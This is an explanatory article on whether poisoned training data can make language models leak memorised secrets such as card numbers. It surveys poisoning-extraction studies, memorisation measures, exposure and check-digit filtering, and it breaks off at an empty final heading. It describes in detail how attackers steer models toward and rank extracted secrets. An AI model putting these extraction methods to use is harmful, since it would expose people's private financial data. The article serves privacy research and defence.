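# Can poisoned training data make a language model reveal memorised secrets such as credit card numbers?

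## Training data, poisoned data and what makes a card number secret

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and occasionally repeat parts of that text word for word. If the text included someone's card number, the model may repeat that too. Data poisoning means adding text to a model's training data to change what the trained model does. The question is whether an attacker can use data poisoning to make a model reveal a secret that was in someone else's data and that the attacker has never seen.

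In experiments, poisoned training data can make a language model reveal memorised secrets, but the result depends heavily on the conditions. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, found that 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed for a six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, extracted twelve-digit numbers, their stand-in for card numbers, in 10 to 80 per cent of training runs with poison and in none without it. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, used poisoned data alone to extract up to 86 per cent of their secrets from language models. Poisoning can also expose text other than numbers. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in one setting, 50 poison samples raised near-verbatim extraction of training text to 3.71 times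 the unpoisoned rate.

Poisoned training data can help an attacker extract a secret if the secret was in the training data, the poison entered training early enough to have an effect, the attacker had at least a rough idea of what to look for, and the attacker could query the finished model. Poisoning cannot extract a secret that was not in the training data.

### How a model learns a sentence

The sentence "Please put the hotel on my card, 4046 6534 5678 9010" is invented. The number comes from a leaflet in which Visa illustrates the layout of its cards, and it is not valid, as the arithmetic below shows.

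A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe training as repeating this prediction over an enormous body of text. For example, given "Please put the hotel on my", the model might assign "card" a probability of 0.6. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If that token was "card", the loss is 0.51. If the model had assigned "card" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

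Training treats a card number like any other text. Suppose for simplicity that each digit is one token. A model that has never seen the number has no information favouring one account digit over another, so its best prediction gives each possible digit a probability of about one in ten, for a loss of 2.3 per digit. Training raises the probability of the digit that actually occurs at each position. The model always predicts that digit from the correct earlier digits, because the training program supplies the true text regardless of the model's earlier predictions.

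For a secret s of T tokens that follows a prefix x, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(s_T | x, s₁, …, s_{T−1})

The probability that a model produces a full card number is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct digit. If it gives each of sixteen digits a probability of 0.9, the full number has a probability of only 0.19, and it needs 0.99 per digit to reach 0.85. A model can therefore hold a good deal of information about a number and still usually get it wrong.

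Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It uses mostly text from the web and produces a model that predicts text well. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training on narrower data. Jurafsky and Martin describe one round that trains the model to follow instructions and another that trains it to give answers people prefer. A company may add its own round. Panda and colleagues consider a firm that continues training a pretrained model on employees' emails, Slack messages and internal wikis. Card numbers are presumably more common in such text than on the open web. When the firm trains the model to predict this text, it uses the same loss as in pretraining, so the digits enter the weights in the same way.

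A trained model produces probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to choose the text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, lowering the temperature from its ordinary setting to 0.1 raises the leading word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95.

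The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects whether a secret can leak. Suppose the true first digit has a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one has 0.45. Greedy decoding will never produce the secret from that prompt, however often the attacker asks, but sampling can. If the model gives the complete number a probability P, then N independent samples contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − P)^N. A number with a one per cent chance on each try therefore has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred tries, though the attacker still has to recognise it among the other outputs. Some services also return the model's probabilities, which lets an attacker rank candidate numbers without waiting for the model to write any of them.

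### What poisoning is, and what it is not

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. Before Tramèr and colleagues, most work on poisoning studied damage to the model's behaviour, such as making it fail in general or go wrong on chosen inputs. They studied privacy instead, asking whether an attacker who can "write" to a dataset by adding training text can more easily "read" entries that belong to others. They assume a fairly weak attacker, who adds data once, takes no further part in training, and afterwards can only query the trained model.

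Tampering with a model's weights is a different and stronger attack than poisoning its training data, because the attacker chooses the weights or the training procedure directly. Poisoned data changes the weights only through the victim's own training program, running as the victim intended. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who builds and publishes a malicious model, then waits for somebody to download it and merge it with their own. Federated learning also allows such tampering. Several parties each train a copy of a model on their private data and send only the weight changes to a central server, so a dishonest participant can send whatever changes it likes.

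Al Mamun and colleagues achieved success rates on language models of up to 100 per cent when the attacker could alter the loss function and up to 86 per cent when the attacker could only contribute data. They consider the lower figure more important because most attackers outside federated learning have no access to the training program. It is also the only one of the two relevant to a question about poisoned training data.

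Prompting a finished model differs from poisoning its training data. A cunning prompt may get a chatbot to reveal something, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model. Every extraction attack ends with prompts of this kind, including attacks that begin with poisoning. Poisoning makes those prompts more effective, so a fair test of its effect compares the results with those from the same prompts on a model trained without the poison.

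Many applications also place documents in the model's context, the text it processes while it answers. A customer-service assistant, for example, might search a company's files and add the relevant emails to the customer's question. If it then repeats a card number from one of those emails, the number came from the context and need not be in the model's weights. An attacker can plant instructions in such a document to cause this leak. NIST classes that as indirect prompt injection and lists control over documents as a separate capability from control over training data. Removing the email from the files stops this leak, but a number in the weights stays there even after the company has deleted every copy of the original.

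Poisoned data can affect only training that has not yet happened. A web page published today cannot alter a model whose training ended last month, although it may end up in the data for the next one. A message typed to a chatbot is only a prompt at first, but if the developer later trains on its chat logs without filtering them, the message becomes training data, and possibly poison. Panda and colleagues list this as one way an attacker could get text into the training data.

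It is less settled whether the poison must come before the secret in training. In all of Panda and colleagues' experiments, the model was trained on the poison first, and they raise the concern that similar poison added after the secret might make the model forget it. Tramèr and colleagues put the poison and the secret in the same training set. A model could also memorise a secret during pretraining and be poisoned during later fine-tuning, but poisoned data has no effect on a model that nobody will train again.

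### How much of a card number is unknown

Only some of the digits in a card number are unpredictable. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the number has three parts: an issuer number, an account number assigned by the issuer, and a check digit calculated from all the digits before it. The current international standard, ISO (2017), provides for eight issuer digits, one to ten account digits and the check digit, up to nineteen in all. Older cards have six issuer digits. Visa's cards still have sixteen digits in total, and according to Visa's *Why did the payments industry adopt the 8-digit BIN standard?*, the company now assigns only eight-digit issuer numbers to new cards.

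The check digit, the last digit of a card number, is calculated with the Luhn algorithm, a public formula from the 1950s that catches typing errors. The algorithm leaves out the check digit and doubles every second digit of the rest, starting with the rightmost and moving left. It subtracts 9 from any result greater than 9, then adds these results to the digits that were not doubled. The check digit is whatever brings the total to a multiple of ten.

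The first fifteen digits of the number in the invented sentence are 4 0 4 6 6 5 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 0 1. After the doubling, they become 8 0 8 6 3 5 6 4 1 6 5 8 9 0 2, which add up to 71. The last digit would have to be 9, but Visa printed a 0, so the number fails the check.

The checksum does not keep a card number secret, since anyone can compute it, but it is mildly useful to an attacker. Only one final digit is valid for any given first fifteen, so the check rejects nine in ten random strings. It also rejects any model output with exactly one wrong digit, and an attacker who is missing one digit in a known position can use it to work out the digit. Panda and colleagues say attackers can use the checksum to verify what they have extracted. This slightly overstates its value, because one in ten invented numbers also passes, and a pass does not show that the card exists or that its number was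 in the training data.

How many candidates remain depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. For a sixteen-digit card:

| Digits already known | Unknown digits | Possible strings | Strings that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 12 | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| Six issuer digits | 10 | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Eight issuer digits | 8 | 100 million | 10 million |
| First six and last four | 6 | 1 million | 100,000 |

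The top row matches Panda and colleagues' experiments. They exempt the first four digits of a card number, on the ground that these do not identify a person, and count the other twelve as secret, so a blind guess has one chance in a trillion. The third row is a better comparison for an attacker who knows the issuer. Eight of the sixteen digits identify the issuer and one is a check digit, which leaves seven account digits, or 10 million possible values. The bottom row is also plausible, because the card industry's security standard allows a receipt to show the first six and last four digits. The six hidden digits have as many possible values as the six-digit secrets in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, before the check digit rules out nine tenths of the card values. A 10 per cent success rate is far above chance on every row, but one in a trillion is the chance for an attacker who knows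 unusually little.

The account digits that remain after these deductions are a strict test of memory. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model stores and reproduces particular training text, from inference, in which it works something out from the context. A model can infer much personal information. For example, it can often guess somebody's work email address from their name and employer, so a correct guess does not show that it ever saw the address. But it cannot infer a card's account digits from the hotel or the cardholder's name, and even with a perfect grasp of English and banking it would have only a one in ten chance of guessing each digit.

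A model's loss, averaged over many randomly chosen digit strings it has not seen, cannot fall below 2.3 per digit. If the loss is clearly lower on strings that were in the training data, the model has stored something about those strings. This argument works only for the unpredictable digits. A model may well produce the right issuer digits for a named bank because thousands of other cards share them. Some complete numbers, such as the samples that card companies print in their leaflets, may also appear on many public pages, so a model that reproduces one has memorised it without revealing a secret.

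## What counts as memorised, and what only looks like it

A model has memorised a secret if it gives the exact string a much higher probability than it would have without training on it. Checking this directly would mean training a second model on the same data minus the secret, which is usually too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead use measures that need less computation, but these can give different results for the same model and card number. The measures differ mainly in what the tester may put in the prompt and how many outputs the tester collects.

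### Producing the exact string

The broadest measure is extractable memorisation. Write Gen(p) for the text that a model generates from a prompt p. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a training string x extractably memorised if somebody without access to the training data can construct a prompt p such that

Gen(p) = x

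The definition is too broad as it stands because it allows any prompt, and a capable chatbot will repeat most sentences on request. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 3,000 from after it. It reproduced 70.1 per cent of the old passages and 70.6 per cent of the new ones. The model was copying from the prompt, so repeating the old passages doesn't show that it had memorised them.

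To test for discoverable extraction, the tester splits a real training passage into a prefix p and a continuation x, prompts the model with exactly p, and checks whether Gen(p) = x. For the invented hotel sentence, the tester would enter "Please put the hotel on my card," and see whether the model continues with the right sixteen digits. Only someone who has the training data can run this test properly. An attacker has to guess the prefix, so Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable extraction as an upper bound on what attackers can get.

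Prompting a model with the true prefix does not give a strict upper bound on how much memorised text it can reproduce, because the result depends on how much of the prefix the tester supplies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that some memorised text appears only when the prompt contains a long stretch of the original. For example, a model that can't continue an email from six words may be able to when given the whole preceding paragraph.

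The continuation is conventionally at least 50 tokens long. Nasr and colleagues found that, apart from direct quotations, recent news articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with an older training set, and they doubled that figure to choose the length. A card number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but short matches in ordinary prose are poor evidence of memorisation. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested 10-token continuations from Wikipedia, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of those in its training data. They estimated a rate of 1.84 per cent for comparable text it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction.

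A model cannot predict account digits from the surrounding text, so a short match can be strong evidence of memorisation, provided the tester counts only the digits that the model could not have worked out.

### One attempt or many

Most studies of discoverable extraction use greedy decoding, which gives one output and so a yes-or-no result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss memorised text. In one example, each of the first 36 tokens of the true continuation was the model's most likely next token, but the 37th was only the second most likely. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different 37th token and never returned to the original text. Sampling produced the whole 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2 per cent, or about once in six attempts.

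Hayes and colleagues therefore measure probabilistic extraction, which builds on the formula for repeated sampling. If P is the probability that one sample contains the true continuation, the tester chooses a number of samples N and a required probability q, and counts the string as extractable if

1 − (1 − P)^N ≥ q, or equivalently N ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − P)

Suppose P is 0.1. The chance that ten samples all miss is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.35, so the chance of at least one hit is 65 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 29 samples. The tester can calculate P without drawing any samples by feeding the model the true text once and multiplying the probabilities it gave each correct token.

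Hayes and colleagues set no standard values for N and q, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be too high for personal data. They also point out that a card number obtained on the sixth attempt is as usable as one obtained on the first.

Near-verbatim extraction instead accepts any output within a distance ε of the true continuation. The tester chooses how to measure distance, for example by the number of tokens that differ. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the greedy output differs from the book only by ending in an ellipsis instead of a full stop. An exact-match test would not count this as extraction, which seems plainly wrong for a novel.

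A card number with one wrong digit is a different number, so a claim of full extraction should require an exact match. A near miss is still useful to an attacker. If exactly one of the sixteen digits is wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, the check-digit rule allows only one correction at each position, which leaves sixteen candidates. If the attacker is sure of the eight issuer digits, only eight candidates remain.

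### Exposure

A high probability on its own does not show that a model has memorised something. As Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, point out, any decent model of English will find "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. They compare like with like instead. They insert a canary, a made-up secret such as a random number in a fixed sentence, into the training data. After training, they rank the canary against every other number that could have filled the same gap, with the most probable at rank 1. If R is the set of possible values, then

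exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank)

A six-digit secret has a million possible values, so identifying it completely takes log₂ of a million, or 19.9 bits. In the poisoning experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the median secret took 230 guesses. A secret with that rank has an exposure of 12.1 bits, which is 19.9 minus log₂ of 230 (7.8).

| Rank among a million values | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
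| 230 | 12.1 |
| 9,018 | 6.8 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

Every halving of the rank adds one bit. The formula comes from counting guesses. An attacker needs about 500,000 guesses on average to find a six-digit secret without the model and 230 with the model's ranking, a ratio of about 2,170. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 11.1, and Carlini and colleagues add one bit to simplify the formula.

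Exposure also measures how surprising a result would be if the model had stored nothing. In that case, a randomly chosen secret would have a 0.023 per cent chance of ranking in the top 230 of a million. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues arrive at the same quantity with a different test, which measures the share of comparable strings, including the suspected one, that score at least as high as it does. If the comparable strings are all the other six-digit values, that share is the rank divided by a million, and exposure is its negative base-2 logarithm.

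How much a given number of bits reveals depends on how many candidates there are. An attacker who has a receipt showing a card's first six and last four digits faces 100,000 valid candidates, so 16.6 bits reveal the number completely. If the attacker knows only the eight issuer digits, there are 10 million candidates, and 16.6 bits rank the true number 100th. With twelve digits hidden, there are a trillion strings, which is too many to score one by one. For large sets, Carlini and colleagues score a random sample and fit a curve to estimate how many of the rest would rank above the secret.

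A secret can have high exposure even if the model does not readily write it out, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures recovery separately. Carlini and colleagues describe a small model trained on financial news plus one sentence containing the random number 281265017. The model ranked that number first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers and gave it about fifteen times the probability of the runner-up, which differed in a single digit. But the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have got the first digit wrong.

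### Correct answers that do not come from memory

All of these measures start from a string the tester knows was in the training data, but a model can sometimes produce such a string without having stored it.

In association, the prompt gives a person's name and the model supplies their details. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) was the first work to distinguish this from memorisation, which it defined as reproducing personal data when given its original context. It concluded that the models leaked some data through memorisation but were poor at linking data to its owner. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that models were much better at associating commonsense facts than at associating names with contact details.

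When a model answers a name prompt correctly, it may have memorised the answer or guessed it. A work email address may be only a guess, but a model that returns all sixteen digits of the person's card number has almost certainly memorised the link between the name and the number.

A model can also appear to have memorised text by reconstructing it from cues, when the prompt already contains most of the answer. Business emails often end with a telephone number and a fax number that differ only in the last digit. Given the first, a model can produce most of the second by copying.

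Finally, a model that has learned what card numbers look like can invent one by starting with a real issuer number and filling in the rest at random. Hayes and colleagues note that attackers can verify card numbers through outside means, but this only shows that the card exists. Suppose a bank has issued two million of the ten million valid numbers under one issuer number. One in five of the valid numbers a model invents under that issuer number would then belong to a real customer, even if that customer's data was never used in training.

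### Testing for memory without cues

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called cue-resistant memorisation. Its premise is that a model that has stored a phone number should be able to produce it from a prompt that does not already reveal most of it. If the successes disappear once the tester removes prompts that reveal most of the number, those prompts were probably supplying the answers.

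They measure how much a prompt p gives away about a target s as

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both the prompt and the target, and |s| is the length of the target. The score is 0 if the two share no characters and 1 if the prompt contains the whole target. Before comparing them, they put everything in lower case and remove punctuation. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits. For email addresses, they drop the ending, such as ".com", score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and average the two scores, weighted by length.

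If someone's first and last names have eleven letters in total and their Gmail address is those names joined by a dot, a prompt with the name followed by the word "email" reveals nearly the whole address. The part before the @ sign scores 1 because the prompt contains all of it, and "Gmail" scores 0.8 because four of its five letters appear in "email". The weighted average is 15/16, or 0.94. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "email" may also make models more likely to guess Gmail.

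The tester then sets a threshold τ and computes the hit rate, HR(τ), the share of targets with c(s, p) below τ that the model reproduces exactly. Luo and colleagues did this in 32 languages, using both the true preceding text and prompts built from names. They found that nearly all hits came from prompts with high overlap.

The study's most persuasive evidence is a control that repeated the test on 16,826 examples from outside the training set, after removing any email address that also appeared in it. At each level of overlap, the model succeeded about as often on these examples as on its own training data. It could not have memorised addresses that were not in its training data, so it must have inferred them. The similar success rates suggest that it mostly inferred the addresses that were in its training data too.

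The overlap formula counts only the longest unbroken run that the prompt and target share, so it can understate how much of the target the prompt reveals. Suppose a prompt contains an eleven-digit number that differs from the target only in the sixth digit. The prompt reveals ten digits, but the longest shared run is five, so the overlap is only 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the example would be counted as hard. The test can also make the opposite error, by excluding an address that the model could have guessed but had also memorised. Luo and colleagues counted hits with greedy decoding alone, so they would have missed any that appear only with repeated sampling.

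These problems matter less for card numbers than for contact details. The hotel prefix contains no digits, so it doesn't overlap with the card number. If a model completes the prefix correctly, cues in the prompt cannot explain the result.

### Whether the difference matters to the victim

Revealing someone's home phone number to a stranger can lead to the same unwanted calls whether the model memorised the number or inferred it. This is a fair objection to any study that dismisses inferred data as harmless, and a good reason for a service to block such outputs whatever their origin.

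Memorised and inferred secrets need different remedies. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists duplicated examples among the factors that increase measured memorisation, so a developer can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, or eliminate it for a particular secret by deleting every copy before training. Neither step stops a model from guessing an email address from its owner's name and employer. Luo and colleagues warn that some methods for editing private data out of a model's weights assume that every correct output was memorised, and so may target memories that do not exist.

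*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), which studied chatbots that keep a history of their users' messages, suggests that users may accept a system using what they told it but object to what it concluded about them.

A poisoning experiment demonstrates extraction only if the model memorised the secrets it outputs, rather than guessing them. If poisoned data made a model more likely to guess addresses from names, the model would output more correct addresses without revealing any it had memorised. An experimenter who counted every correct address would mistake this for a successful extraction attack.

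### Four hard cases

Payment companies publish dummy card numbers for programmers to test with. A model that completes one perfectly and ranks it above every alternative has memorised it by every measure above, but it has revealed no secret because the number was already public. An auditor who searched the model's output for sixteen-digit strings with a valid check digit would report a leak unless they first removed the published numbers.

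Suppose the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number, and the model correctly gives the phone number, which differs only in the last digit. This passes the test for discoverable extraction, but the prompt already contains nine of the ten digits, an overlap of 0.9. Luo and colleagues found hits of this kind when they inspected their results by hand. Given the first nine digits, there are only ten candidates, so the model can have revealed at most 3.3 bits, compared with 33 for a ten-digit number the attacker knows nothing about. One such success is very weak evidence of memorisation. To show memorisation, a tester would need many similar pairs, and a clearly higher success rate on those from the training data than on new ones.

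If a model is given only a person's name and correctly produces an email address made up of their first and last names, it more likely inferred the address than memorised it. The address is much stronger evidence of memorisation if it breaks the pattern, for example with two arbitrary digits after the surname, which a guesser would get right one time in a hundred. The cue-resistant test discards this useful evidence, because the name still makes up most of the address and the overlap with the prompt stays high.

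Whether one correct card number in a million samples is evidence of memorisation depends on how many digits the model had to supply. If the prompt contained all but six digits, a model with no memory of the card would still produce the right six about once in a million attempts, so the hit isn't evidence of memorisation. If eight digits were missing, such a model would have about a 1 per cent chance of even one hit in a million samples, so a hit would be fairly good evidence of memory, but only if the tester chose the number in advance. A tester who compared the same samples with 1,000 different card numbers from the training data, all from the same issuer, should expect about ten matches by luck.

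Suppose the tester directly computes the probability that the model will generate the number and finds that it is one in a million, far above that of any comparable number. The model has then memorised the number, but someone drawing samples would need about three million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues would call this extractable memorisation only if three million queries were a realistic budget. Their definition requires a probability that ordinary prediction cannot explain and near-certain generation within a budget, which they illustrate with 100,000 queries. By that standard, most of the text that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised from *The Da Vinci Code* is not extractable.

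Limiting the number of samples protects secrets less if the service also returns probabilities. Carlini and colleagues built a search that uses these probabilities to find top-ranked secrets efficiently, even when the model assigns very low probability to parts of the secret.

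## Storing a secret versus being steered to reveal it

A model stores a memorised secret in its weights, which stop changing when training ends. Steering means directing the model's output towards a certain kind of text, such as a card number, whether or not the weights hold a real one. A card number that a model prints may therefore be invented, and the model may never print one it has memorised.

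### Four conditions for a leak

An attacker can learn a secret from a model if:

1. the secret was in the training data;
2. the model stored it;
3. the attacker can direct the model to it; and
4. the attacker can recognise it among wrong answers.

If any of these is false, the attacker can do little better than guess. Suppose a travel agency fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails, and an attacker wants the card number of a customer called Maria Lind. She may have given her number only by phone, so no email contains it. The model can still produce sixteen digits when asked for it, but they will be invented or belong to someone else.

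Maria may instead have emailed the number, and the model may not have retained it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted invented biographies and other texts at different stages of a model's pretraining. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

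The model may have stored Maria's number as the continuation of "Please put the hotel on my card,". An attacker who doesn't know that sentence and asks for Maria's card number may get a different one. Even an attacker who gets the right number may not recognise it. If a thousand samples contain 600 different card numbers, one of them Maria's, about 60 of the wrong ones would still pass the check-digit test by chance.

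The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(in the data) × P(stored, if in the data) × P(reached, if stored) × P(recognised, if reached)

Multiplying made-up values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gives the attacker a 0.5 per cent chance of success. Perfect steering would raise the 0.2 to 1 and the chance of success to 2.5 per cent, but no higher, because nine times in ten the model would not have stored the number.

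### Stored or not, steerable or not

| | Attacker can steer the model to card numbers | Attacker cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model has stored the secret | The true number may appear, perhaps among invented ones | The number stays in the weights, unseen |
| Model has not stored the secret | The model invents numbers | No number appears, and there is none to find |

Someone who sees only the output cannot easily tell whether a model has stored a secret. If the model produces card numbers, it may be reproducing them from its training data or making them up. If it produces none, it may have stored none, or it may not have been given the right prompt.

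Language models very often invent contact details when prompted for them. In each run, Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, 5,000 prompts that led up to contact details. Its training data included the Enron emails, a public archive of about half a million messages from the collapsed energy company. An average run produced 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which 27 matched real addresses in the archive, so counting every string as a leak would overstate the known leakage about sixtyfold. It also produced 939 phone numbers, of which 15 matched. The figures of 27 and 15 are minimums, because some of the others may have been real details from elsewhere in the training data, which the researchers did not check.

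The same model produced far more real addresses, 172 per run, when the prompt was just a blank email header. The header did not ask for an address, but it looked like the start of the emails in the training data. Steering a model towards the context in which a secret occurred evidently has a different effect from steering it towards the secret's format.

When Luo and colleagues asked three multilingual models directly for lists of email addresses or phone numbers, less than 1 per cent of the results were real. None of the real ones were among the details that the same models had reproduced when prompted with the original context or a person's name. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had few stable memories of personal data, but it could also mean that different prompts retrieve different memories.

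A model can store a secret without ever revealing it. A customer asking the travel agency's chatbot about train times has no reason to type the sentence that came before Maria's card number in the training data. Safety training can also hide stored text without removing it. So failing to extract a secret is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it. Wei and colleagues say their own tests give only a lower bound on what their models had memorised.

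### Any secret, or this person's secret

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes two aims. In untargeted extraction, the attacker wants any personal detail the model has memorised, whoever it belongs to. In targeted extraction, the attacker wants a particular person's detail, so extracting someone else's real card number counts as a failure.

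Targeted extraction is harder partly because the attacker cannot choose what the model has memorised. GPT-J-6B, the largest model that Makhlouf and colleagues tested, produced 374 real addresses in an average run of blank headers. That is a substantial leak to an untargeted attacker, but the archive held 86,689 addresses that the researchers could verify, so an attacker seeking one of these, picked at random, would have had about a 0.4 per cent chance of finding it in the run.

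The attacker also needs a way to prompt the model for the right person's secret. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) assumes the attacker already has a prefix known or suspected to come from the training data. Even then, the attacker must generate many continuations and rank them to find the true one, whereas in untargeted extraction any memorised passage counts as a success.

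Ranking candidates by probability alone can fail, because values that are common in the training data may outrank the true one. Suppose an attacker wants someone's date of birth, and a prompt containing the person's name gives 1 January 1980 a probability of 0.004 and the true date, 17 March 1972, only 0.002. Furukawa and Oprea correct for this by also measuring each candidate's probability after a generic prompt that names nobody. If that prompt gives 1 January 1980 a probability of 0.005 and 17 March 1972 a probability of 0.0001, adding the name makes the wrong date slightly less likely but the true date twenty times as likely, which is much better evidence of a link to that person.

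Account digits have no popular values of this kind, but a model may rank a published test number above any customer's card.

Furukawa and Oprea tested their method on models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations with invented personal details. Their simulated attackers ranged from one who knew only the person's name to one who had the whole conversation with the personal details blanked out. Knowing even a little about the person's circumstances could substantially improve an attacker's results. All the attackers could see the model's token probabilities, which not every service provides.

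An untargeted attacker doesn't need to match a number to a person but still has to tell memorised strings from invented ones. Luo and colleagues tested eight methods for deciding whether a passage containing an email address had been in a model's training data. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nearly all the scores fell between 0.5 and 0.6. These scores are poor, but they are for ordinary passages, most of which the models had probably not memorised. Wei and colleagues found that such tests work better on text that appears more often in the training data, so the secrets a model has memorised most strongly should be the easiest to recognise.

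### Recall from context and recall from a name

The clearest early evidence that storage and access differ comes from *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, in which Huang, Shao and Chang tested three GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive. They left out Enron's own addresses, which follow an obvious pattern. They then prompted each model either with the text that came before an address in the training data or with the owner's name, and checked the first address it produced. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, gave these results:

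| Prompt | Correct addresses | Share of 3,238 | Correct and not in a standard name pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 preceding tokens | 285 | 8.80% | 42 |
| 50 preceding tokens | 177 | 5.47% | 27 |
| Name, in an imitation of a forwarded email's header | 40 | 1.24% | 4 |
| Name, in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% | 1 |

The model could have guessed some of the correct addresses, so the last column is better evidence of memory. In that column, prompting with the original context still did about ten times as well as the best name prompt.

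The imitation header resembled the text around many addresses in the training data. When the researchers shortened it but kept the name and the part just before the address, the model got no addresses right. If the model had linked names to addresses, the shorter header should have worked about as well. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly continuing memorised sequences, and that the risk to any specific person was therefore low.

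They also told the model which domain an address belonged to and showed it five examples from the same domain. It then got 37 per cent right, but a simple rule that copied the most common pattern in the examples got 47 per cent, so an attacker with that information had no need of the model.

These models were small by today's standards, so their results offer only limited reassurance. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* tested a model with 20 billion parameters and found that it could predict about 3 per cent of email addresses and 1 per cent of phone numbers. In *Hubble*, a model with 8 billion parameters supplied missing details from planted biographies with nearly 100 per cent accuracy when each biography had appeared 16 times in the training data and the prompt contained most of the other details. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the person's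 name.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) explain in *Physics of Language Models* why a name can be a poor prompt. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts in a fixed order. The models learned the texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, but the models answered only 9.7 per cent of questions about the other half correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

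To see where the models kept the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier did little better than chance until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could read the employer as soon as the person's name appeared.

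A card number that appears in a single email is much like a fact that appears in a single biography. The model is likely to associate the number with the words just before it, so prompting with the original sentence should reveal it far more reliably than prompting with the cardholder's name. Fine-tuning on questions did not fix this problem in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, so an attacker may not be able to use later training to link the number to the cardholder if the model hasn't already done so.

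The gap between storage and access also exists in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it from the original text preceding it, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without first writing out their reasoning. The problem was worst for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages, but directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of those it had stored.

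Wikipedia is a favoured source of training data, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a model stores a number from one email. The more relevant finding is that models had trouble answering questions that reversed the order in which a fact appeared in the text, but when given a list of answers, they picked the right one about as well as they did for questions in the original order. An attacker who can score candidate secrets may therefore identify one that the model would not produce when asked.

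### Data that became extractable later

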